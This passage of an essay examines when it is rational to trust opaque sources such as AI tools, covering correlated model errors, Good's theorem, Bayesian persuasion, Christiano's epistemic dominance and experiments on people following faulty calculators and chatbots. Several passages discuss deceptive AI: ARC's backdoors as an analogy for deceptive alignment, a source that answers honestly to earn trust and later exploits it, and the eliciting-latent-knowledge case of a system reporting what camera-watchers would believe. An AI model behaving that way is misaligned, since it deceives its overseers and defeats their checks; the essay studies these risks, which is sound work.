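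Triggers may not be random in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, is interested in AI systems that might behave well in training in order to act differently later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledges that such a system's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation rather than being random. Training a copy from scratch might also reproduce the original problem. ARC thinks the defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy, and suggests that defenders could learn more by observing how a model was trained.

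### Does it help to ask several tools?

Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the Pentium bug public, found that three different Pentiums gave the same wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, while an older computer got it right. The Pentiums' agreement was no evidence that their answer was right, because they all used the same faulty lookup table.

If three tools each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of questions. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The programs were very good, and six never failed in a million tests. But on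 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two tests eight failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not just if it is 0. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and shared faults turned up across both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

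Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the idea. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131 in one study. In another, combining different models brought less than half of the improvement expected if their failures were independent.

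Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using a model to grade a weaker one therefore overstates the weaker model's accuracy, because the grader accepts the mistakes they share.

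A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, including about nine out of ten of the questions the vote got wrong. The user could have taken disagreement among the models as a warning, but could not have told from it which model was right.

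A group of n voters with correlation ρ is worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three AI-generated trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, which made them worth 1.03 independent signals. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal, while independent signals would be expected to reach 64.9%. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth no more than about ten independent ones.

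Voting can overcome a shared influence that only adds noise, but not one that misleads most of the voters. Suppose each voter has an 80% chance of being right on 90% of questions, but a misleading phrase in the other 10% lowers that chance to 30%. A single voter is right 75% of the time. A very large group will be right on almost all of the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy will be very close to 90%, and adding more voters will not raise it. An adversary who knows what misleads one of the models may be able to mislead all of them, particularly if they learned from the same data.

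A better approach is to choose tools that are likely to fail in different ways, as Nicely did with an older computer, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the 1980s the Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and switched the lights to red whenever the results differed. This works when there is a safe default and someone reacts to the warning, but it doesn't help when both tools make the same mistake.

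### Ramanujan's unproved theorems

So far, the user could check a sample of the tool's answers that resembled the rest. The problem is harder when nobody can check the kind of answers that matter. This problem came up in 2019 in connection with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who recorded nearly 3,900 results, often without proof, and credited his insights to a goddess. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of the results.

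*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. According to the post, such step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results but probably could not reproduce the intuition behind them. This was a problem for Christiano, who wanted a process like HCH to capture everything useful in another reasoner's beliefs.

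In a discussion with Dai the following month, Christiano answered that a reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan's claims have always turned out to be true when someone checked them, that supports the general hypothesis "process P outputs true statements", which also covers claims nobody can check. Christiano added that this hypothesis must have been more probable at the outset than its rival, "P outputs true statements just in the cases I can check".

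The condition is necessary because both hypotheses predict the same record. Suppose a user starts out 10% confident that a source is always right, 1% confident that it is right only where the user can check, and 89% confident that it makes ordinary mistakes in at least one answer in a hundred. After the user has checked 3,000 answers and found them all correct, the third hypothesis is practically ruled out. The odds between the first two are still ten to one, so the user is now about 91% confident in the first and 9% in the second, and another million correct answers would not change this.

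Dai objected that the rival hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would not be safe, especially in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. It is the worst case his condition allows, since he required only that the first hypothesis be more probable than the second. Dai was also right about repetition. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent sources, each with odds of ten to one in favour of being sound, the chance that all are sound is about one in 14,000. At a thousand to one, it is about 90%.

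The user must estimate the odds from what they know about how the source works. Ramanujan died in 1920 and could not have known which of his claims people would prove decades later, so it would be odd if he had been right about only those. But even a source with no intention to deceive may be right only where people can check. In 1913 Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, and that its error stayed small however large the number became. The formula fits very well as far as anyone could then count, but the claim about its error is false.

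Christiano also replied that a source that is right only in the checked cases is probably not catastrophic unless it pursues a goal of its own, telling the truth to earn trust and exploiting that trust later. He made an exception for such a source to his rule that a good record is enough. Twenty years of honest accounts are what we would expect both from an honest bookkeeper and from a thief waiting for access to the main account. To tell the two apart, the user needs to know something about the source that its answers do not reveal.

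The exception seems right, but the line between catastrophic and harmless is less sharp than Christiano suggests in his reply. Even unplanned errors in unchecked answers can do lasting damage if they are all biased in the same direction and later reasoning builds on them.

Surprise checks give some protection against a patient source. If the user picks answers to verify at random after the source has given them, the source cannot give good answers only where it will be checked. But it can still tell which kinds of question can be verified, and a source that answers both mathematical and moral questions could easily tell them apart.

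### Is reliability enough?

Scientists face a version of this problem when they use computer simulations too fast and complex for anyone to follow. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that relying on them can still be justified. On their view, called computational reliabilism, what matters is that a process consistently gives good results, and people can have evidence of this without understanding the process. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, lists the four kinds of evidence they have in mind:

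- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

This is a better basis for reliance than a bare count of correct answers. If several models built on different assumptions agree on a forecast, their agreement is less likely to result from a mistake in one assumption. Past failures can show where a method breaks down. But all four kinds of evidence mostly come from ordinary use. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. People see a colourful jumble, but when the patch appears in a photograph, classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else is in it. Testing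 the classifiers on ordinary photographs, however many, would not have revealed this weakness.

Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes scientific practice well, but objects that it leaves out trust. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that such dependence requires more than reliability. We rely on a bridge and are disappointed if it fails, but we trust its engineers, who can betray us and be held responsible. Until recently, someone always understood an instrument and could answer for it. Many AI systems have no such person, because even their developers do not fully understand how the systems reach their results.

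Someone who only wants correct answers may not need anyone to be responsible for them. A thermometer with a long record of accurate readings is no less accurate because its maker has died. But responsibility matters when a track record is weakest as evidence. The tax office cannot detect a well-hidden trigger by testing the model, but it can investigate the company that built it and make tampering a crime. That gives the company a reason to be honest, which a record of correct answers cannot do, however long it is. It does not help with faults the company is unaware of, and an honest company that does not understand its own model can promise only that it has not tampered with it.

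## When is it rational to believe a source one cannot inspect?

Users can judge from a source's track record how far to trust it, but that judgment is often shaky. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent who updates its beliefs correctly. This holds even if the agent is unsure how far to trust the source and doesn't know how it works, so the theorem seems to justify consulting an opaque tool.

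### Listening to a tipster

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. The bet wins or loses one dollar, and you can hear a free tip before deciding. Suppose you think the horse has a 40% chance of winning. Betting would lose 20 cents on average, so without the tip you would not bet. Suppose also that the tipster predicts a win half the time, and that you would put the horse's chances at 60% if he predicts a win and 20% if he predicts a loss. If you listen, you will bet only when he predicts a win, gaining 20 cents on average. Since he does so half the time, the tip is worth 10 cents.

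You only need some opinion about how the horse's chances depend on what the tipster says, even if he is a bad tipster. If his predictions were reliably wrong, you would bet when he predicted a loss and make the same 10 cents. If they had nothing to do with the horse's chances, you would ignore them and lose nothing.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a short version of the general proof. Let p(k) be the probability of hearing the answer k, and let V(a, k) be the expected value of the act a if k is true. The two options are then worth:

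- choosing now: the maximum over a of Σ p(k) V(a, k)
- listening first: Σ p(k) × the maximum over a of V(a, k)

Let a* be the best act to choose now. It will still be available after you hear k, so the best act at that point is worth at least V(a*, k). This holds for every k, so listening first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more if you might hear something that would make another act better than a*.

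### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Listening costs nothing and doesn't change what the acts are worth. Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel until a plot summary reveals the villain.
- Listening doesn't affect the facts on which the decision depends.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and the agent will know which one it has received.
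- The agent will update by the rules of probability, will then choose the best act, and knows this in advance.

Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extended the result to agents who are unsure what they have learned, provided they adjust their beliefs in the right way.

Ahmed and Salow dispute the third assumption. They describe a clock without markings, whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance gives the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you should now consider "even" twice as likely as "odd", although the position is odd. The reverse happens at every even position. If somebody sells bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, a person who glances first will always buy the losing one.

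You could avoid this by reasoning that you learn "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. But on Ahmed and Salow's account, you can't tell that this is exactly what you have learned. Some philosophers deny that you can learn something without being able to tell exactly what you learned, and this version of the example fails if a glance leaves most of your confidence on the middle position. Still, an agent that absorbs a tool's bias without noticing is in a similar situation, because it can't correct for an influence it doesn't know about.

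For people, the fourth assumption is the weakest. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can do harm if people take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people who saw a biased algorithm's answers became more biased, whereas an ideal updater would have learned the algorithm's bias and corrected for it.

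### A prosecutor who never lies

An agent that meets all four assumptions can even listen to a source that is trying to influence it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The judge sees his choices, and the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

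His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. (If she insisted on slightly more than 50%, the prosecutor would have to settle for slightly fewer convictions.)

When the judge acquitted everyone, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 whom the investigation cleared, which is again 70. The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from 0% to 60%, a total variation distance of 0.6, without making her less accurate. A source can therefore greatly change the outcome of deliberation without harming the agent who deliberates.

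The judge hasn't gained anything either. A thorough investigation would have let her decide correctly every time, but the prosecutor designed his so that all the benefit went to him. The 30 innocent people now in prison have been harmed. Good's theorem applies only to the person deciding, by that person's own standards, so it doesn't rule out harm to others.

The judge's rationality also limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get. Whatever the investigation, her degree of belief in guilt must average 30% over all defendants. Here it is 0% for 40 of them and 50% for the other 60. If she convicts only when her belief reaches some threshold, the share she convicts can't exceed 30% divided by that threshold. With a threshold of 90%, she would convict at most a third of defendants, and only a tenth of those would be innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor would gain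 no more if he could lie or withhold results, as long as the judge knew he could.

### If the judge takes the investigation to be neutral

The judge in this example knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but the user of an opaque tool often doesn't know how it was designed. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation is neutral, with a 10% error rate for both the guilty and the innocent. When it incriminates someone, she will be 79% sure of guilt, since 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79, although the true probability is 50%.

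With the investigation described above, her verdicts stay the same and she is still right 70% of the time. But if she also gives the harshest sentence whenever she is at least 75% sure, her overconfidence will lead her to give it to 30 innocent people.

A prosecutor who knows of her mistake can do much better for himself by ordering a forensic test that reports a match for everybody and then truthfully announcing each match.

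| Investigation | Convicted, out of 100 | Innocent among them | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Thorough | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best, judge understands it | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Match for everybody, judge thinks it neutral | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Suppose 70% of defendants are innocent, and an investigation incriminates all the guilty and a share f of the innocent. A judge who follows it is right with probability 1 − 0.7f. This falls below 70% once f exceeds 3/7, the point at which a judge who understood the investigation would stop convicting. Her protection therefore comes from knowing how the reports depend on the truth, rather than from the prosecutor's honesty about the results.

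A well-founded suspicion helps even without complete knowledge. Suppose the judge thinks the investigation is probably neutral but has probability q of being rigged to incriminate everyone. An incriminating report then makes guilt at least 50% likely only if q is at most one third. If q is higher, she should ignore the report and acquit. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether a political leader has dictated it. The firm can still learn from the report, but how much it learns depends on how likely it thinks interference is.

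For the user of an opaque tool, estimating q is easier than understanding the tool, but still hard. A judge who puts q at one in ten when it is really one in two will keep convicting, and will be right less often than if she had never listened. Good's theorem will still imply that she can expect to benefit from listening, because it calculates the expected benefit from her own beliefs.

### Letting the source decide

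Few people work out how a calculator's answers depend on the truth. They adopt the answer as their own without redoing the reasoning, which is what deference means. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask what opinion of a source would justify this. Their answer is a condition called total trust:

E[X | S(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, t is any number, S(X) is the source's estimate of X, E is your own estimate, and the vertical bar means "given that". The condition is that if all you learn is that the source's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate of X should be at least t. It follows that if all you learn is that the source's estimate is at most t, yours should be at most t.

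Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust a source if and only if, for every possible decision, you would expect to do at least as well by using its probabilities with your own goals as by using your present opinions. Without total trust, relying on the source can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that whenever the source values a painting at €100 or more, you would expect it to be worth only €90. If you were offered either the painting or €99.99 in cash, relying on the source would lead you to take the painting in just those cases where you would rather have the cash. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

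The condition is demanding enough that even a reliable calculator can fail it. Suppose its record has convinced you that it is right 99.9% of the time, whatever it answers. You want to know whether 48 × 23 is more than 1,100, and it shows 1,104. If you treat the display as complete certainty, you don't totally trust it, because its estimate of the probability is 100% and yours is 99.9%. Suppose a bet pays one euro if the calculator is right and costs €10,000 if it is wrong. If you acted on the 100% estimate, you would accept the bet and lose about €9 on average. If you treat the display as "99.9% likely" instead, the condition holds, and you can use the calculator's estimate to decide any bet on this question. So a user can totally trust a fallible tool, but only if its answers are read with the right error rate.

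Trust in a source one cannot inspect has to be limited to a subject, as trust in a calculator is limited to arithmetic. For trust limited in this way, Dorst and colleagues prove that willingness to hand over decisions implies total trust, but they only conjecture the converse.

### Trusting without copying

Total trust doesn't mean copying the source's estimates. *Local Trust*, a post about the same research, gives the example of a weather forecaster named Alice:

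| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

When Alice says the chance of rain is 75%, you should think it is 70%. But you would still rather let her bet on rain for you than bet without her. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. It rains 40% of the time, so on your own you would never buy one. Alice would buy when her forecast is 75% or 100%. Her purchases at 75% lose 2 cents on average and those at 100% gain 28, so letting her bet gains you an average of 1.2 cents per day. If you could hear her forecast and decide for yourself, you would buy only when she said 100%, and gain an average of almost 1.9 cents per day.

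Even when a source is better informed than you are, what you know about its habits can still be useful evidence. This supports *Deference to AI* (2025), which argues that people should weigh an AI system's answers as part of their total evidence. According to the rival view, preemptionism, an authority's answer should replace your own reasons. Replacing them is simpler, and may be safer for a user who tends to overrule good advice, but with Alice it would have reduced your winnings by a third.

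Many philosophers have held that deferring to an expert means copying her opinions. Their principle, known as Reflection, is that if you learn an expert's probabilities, you should adopt them. This fails when experts doubt themselves, as your own future self usually does. Suppose your future self is only 80% sure that it is the better judge. If you learned that it was and then copied its opinions, you would be only 80% sure of something you had just learned. Under a popular repair, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning the same thing. But that rule lets you defer to an expert who you know is always wrong. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, there are two possibilities and the expert gives 80% to whichever is false. Once you learn her exact probabilities, you can work out which possibility is true, so the repaired rule is satisfied, yet every bet she made for you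 would lose. Total trust excludes this expert while still allowing for self-doubt.

Total trust is a good description of the attitude Christiano reported in 2017, when he said he was happy to leave questions to his future self. It requires an expectation rather than the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. But the source he trusts is his future self together with its calculators, SAT solvers and textbooks, so he can't totally trust it if he expects the tools to mislead that self. The condition therefore includes a judgement about the tools but leaves the basis for that judgement unexplained.

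### When one source knows everything useful in another

Total trust compares a source with the person who relies on it. Christiano's 2019 post *Towards formalizing universality* compares two sources. He had in mind a person who oversees an opaque program with the help of a question-answering system, which might be a large team of people or a debate between AI systems. The person wants to be sure that the system has missed nothing that the program in some sense knows. Christiano's condition for this is epistemic dominance. One set of estimates, E₁, dominates another, E₂, if

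E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E without a number stands for the estimates of the person judging the two sources. X is any quantity that can't be arbitrarily large, and Φ is any reasonably simple-to-define fact about the two sources' estimates, such as "the first estimate of X is near 30 and the second is near 50". The left side is what the person expects X to be after learning that fact, and the right side is what they then expect the first source's estimate of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, nothing the person could learn about the second source would give them a reason to depart from the first.

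Suppose X is the number of heads in two fair coin tosses. If the first source saw both tosses and the second saw only one, the first dominates. If each saw a different toss, the first no longer dominates, because the second has information the first lacks. In that case, a source that saw a head estimates 1.5, because the other toss has an even chance of being heads. But if you learn that both sources estimate 1.5, you know that both tosses came up heads, so your own estimate should be 2.

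No source could meet the simpler requirement that E₁ be more accurate about everything, because even true evidence moves some estimates in the wrong direction, and an ignorant source sometimes guesses right. Dominance is still stricter than total trust, since it requires equality. Alice would fail it, because you expect rain only 70% of the time when she forecasts 75%. Dominance probably has the same trouble with experts who doubt themselves. Christiano notes that the condition becomes tricky when X concerns the behaviour of the sources, and he restricts Φ partly for this reason.

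Christiano calls a question-answering system universal if it dominates every program when given slightly more resources than that program. The person judging would then not expect any program to trick the system, though some might still do so by luck.

### Why trust something nobody understands?

A person can have reason to trust a program without understanding its methods. Christiano gives the example of a program that searches through many simpler programs for one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then runs that program on a new picture. Its success on the old pictures is a reason to expect it to be right about the new one, even if nobody understands how it works. A universal system would lose knowledge by ignoring it, so the system has to work out everything that the program's methods imply about the new picture. This example answers the objection that the definition of a universal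 system is empty because people have no reason to trust methods they don't understand, and the system can simply use any method they do trust.

He adds that such searches can happen within a larger process without anyone planning them. In a large group of people, ideas compete, and the ones that spread may work for reasons that no member could give. The same is true of much that people learn from their culture, so a deliberator who accepted only methods with a known justification would have to reject much of that learning as well as opaque software.

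Some of these methods are easy to absorb. If the winning program uses rules such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", an overseer can apply the rules, see that they fit the evidence, and come to believe them. Christiano's hard case is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a large table with a row and a column for each of many uncertain statements. The number where row i meets column j represents the probability that statements i and j are both true, so the diagonal holds the probabilities of single statements. The table must obey certain rules of probability, such as that if i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. Among the tables that obey these rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads its forecast from the corner.

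A tiny version shows what this does. Take one statement that is certain and two about which nothing is known, and let the unknown ones have probabilities p and q, and probability r of both being true. The determinant is

p(1 − p) q(1 − q) − (r − pq)²

This is largest when p and q are both 1/2 and r is 1/4, so in this case the program treats the unknown statements as independent and equally likely to be true or false. That seems sensible, but it doesn't explain why a table with thousands of rows should forecast the stock market.

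Christiano thinks there is an argument of sorts for the method, but it may be much harder to find than the program and too long for anyone to follow. He uses the example to represent methods that work although no clear argument for them exists. An overseer would then have to rely on the forecaster's record, which covers only the corner of the table. Another entry might amount to an untested belief that a certain bank will fail. To dominate the program, the overseer has to discover which row represents the bank and how much to believe the entry.

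Christiano proposes looking for the simplest explanation of the program's success. One explanation is that the table's rules happen to match what we know about the world, and the table with the largest determinant happens to give good forecasts. The other is that the rows stand for banks and share prices, and the world tends to be as the table with the largest determinant describes it. The second explanation accounts for both facts at once. If it is also simpler, a careful reasoner will come to prefer it, and will then have grounds to believe the untested entries too. Christiano calls this discussion speculative, and nobody has shown that such a reasoner would reach the right conclusion. As in his exchange with Dai about Ramanujan, he hopes that the general hypothesis will start out more probable than its rivals.

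Trust in an opaque tool can rest on more than its track record. Programmers trust new code after a few tests because they already had reasons to expect it to work. Similarly, when a process f designs a new method g, Christiano writes that "we trust g because we trust f and it trusts g." An overseer who has absorbed what f knows will also know f's reasons for choosing g. This is similar to a person trusting their future self to choose its own textbooks. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this case and much more worried about methods that just happen to work.

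### Which beliefs, and from whose viewpoint?

The first of two large gaps Christiano admits is that programs don't come with labelled beliefs. An observer has to ascribe beliefs to them, and can do so in many ways. The observer might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one move's gain in time). If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, the observer might say that it knows the number is prime. Dominance has to hold for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, but Christiano has no definition of "reasonable". His rough test is that the ascription must not itself do the difficult reasoning. A program that simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking might count as having beliefs about their conversation, or the observer might be supplying those beliefs.

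One commenter objected that a program's outputs can't determine its beliefs or its preferences, so the observer will always have to add assumptions. This is less of a problem for Christiano's approach, which doesn't look for a single correct set of beliefs. Crediting a sorting program with views on what pleases God doesn't make the program harder to dominate, because nothing it does makes those views accurate. The difficult cases are those where the program has done real work and the observer's interpretation has added to it.

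The second gap is that dominance fails if the person judging knows any fact that the first source doesn't. Suppose you have secretly chosen the second of two envelopes, and X is the amount of money in it. The first source knows that the first envelope contains €10 and the second €30, but not which one you chose, so it estimates X at €20. Once you learn what the source believes about each envelope, you expect €30. The source fails the test even if it knows everything the other source knows and has reasoned perfectly. The comments under the post discuss a weaker condition, but that condition also fails in cases like this.

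Whether this kind of trust is rational therefore depends on one's viewpoint. Google's engineers might have good reason to believe that their AI system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs has none. It is also unclear how to interpret a guarantee from the viewpoint of someone who knows less than we do. Christiano imagines learning that an AI system would look safe to you if you knew little chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly pleased, although the system might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He considers the dependence on a viewpoint a defect of the definition. A better definition would probably need an account of when a belief is justified, and philosophers have long sought such an account without finding one precise enough for this purpose.

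Later work has narrowed the problem more than solved it. In follow-up posts Christiano preferred a different definition, which compares a system only with itself. Under this definition, the system's explicit answers should contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, called a similar property "belief closure". In 2021 ARC took up the related question of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, which it called "eliciting latent knowledge". In ARC's example the system guards a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the cameras. Training might produce a system that answers truthfully about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe, and both would give the same answers wherever people can check them.

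## How often do people and AI models notice that a tool is wrong?

Dai thought an ordinary textbook was unlikely to permanently derail deliberation, because deliberation can eventually recover from the book's mistakes. But people rarely correct mistakes they haven't noticed, so this argument depends partly on how often they notice them. Psychologists have measured this by giving people deliberately faulty tools, and computer scientists have run similar tests on AI models.

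### A calculator that gives wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave 482 undergraduates a series of maths problems and an on-screen calculator, supposedly to test a tutoring program. The calculator gave wrong answers to certain problems in all three studies, but half of the students in Study 1 had a normal calculator for comparison. The researchers counted students as suspicious of an answer if they re-entered the problem or submitted the right answer instead.

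One problem was to subtract 1942 from 1994. Half the students saw only the numbers, while the other half had to work out their grandmother's age in 1994 if she was born in 1942. In Study 1 the calculator added 15% to the answer, so it showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it on this problem, 20 showed suspicion. Another problem was to divide 6,766 by 12, either as bare numbers or as the price of a credit hour at university. The calculator showed 648 instead of about 564, and only 8 of 109 students showed suspicion.

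A little mental arithmetic would have exposed both errors. The answer to the subtraction must end in 2, since 4 minus 2 is 2. 7,200 divided by 12 is 600, so 6,766 divided by 12 must be less than 600.

For Study 2 the researchers raised the error to 120%, after smaller increases had made little difference in pilot tests. The calculator now gave the grandmother's age as 114. They also added two problems with a different kind of error, in which the calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. Study 3 repeated Study 2, but offered $5 gift cards to 12 of the top-scoring 15% of students. The table shows the share of calculator users who showed suspicion on each problem.

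| Problem | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, gift cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, wrong sign | – | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, 3 added | – | 26% | 38% |

Even when the answer was 114, 39% of the users in Study 2 and 45% in Study 3 showed no suspicion. Two of the percentages printed for Study 3 don't match the counts beside them, so the table uses the counts.

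In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious. Putting the problem in a story also helped when the error was large, probably because it gave students another way to judge the answer. Someone who can't subtract in their head may still know that hardly anyone lives to be 114. Making students wait four seconds for each answer, which might have prompted them to estimate it first, had no effect. The gift cards improved scores on the rest of the test but did not make students more suspicious. As far as the researchers could tell, students who had become suspicious kept using the calculator as often as everyone else.

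### Wrong advice that comes with reasons

A calculator shows only a number, but an AI assistant can also give reasons, which may either expose an error or disguise it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people on puzzles that invite a wrong intuitive answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

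In the first experiment, two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

That figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because people often make the same intuitive mistake without help. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so a wrong chatbot answer lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

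In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The payment and the feedback always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In LaCour and colleagues' study, a reward alone did not increase suspicion, which suggests that the feedback mattered more.

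Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were so hard that people did no better than chance. Participants then discussed five of their answers with a language model that had instructions to argue for a particular side. For some people the model was right in each of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the third experiment, the last conversation concerned the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of people it persuaded:

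| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned to distrust the model that was always wrong if they received feedback. Without feedback, they trusted it no less than the model that was always right (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Trust tended to be high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

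Even feedback gave limited protection on questions people were unsure about. The last conversation in the first experiment was about such a question, and a model that participants had just seen give four wrong answers still persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% expected by chance. In the first two experiments, people who were more confident in an answer beforehand were harder to talk out of it. Participants who received feedback could say roughly how often the model had been wrong, but they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations.

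### Do experts notice more?

A tool's errors can mislead even professionals who can often judge a case without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

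In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI system's false markings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers looked at brain scans twice, once with the system's markings and once without. On scans where the system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the markings but only 7 times with them. Very experienced readers did so 19 times either way.

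Wrong AI feedback can also have much milder effects than in the mammogram experiment. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, it lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both overall and among students.

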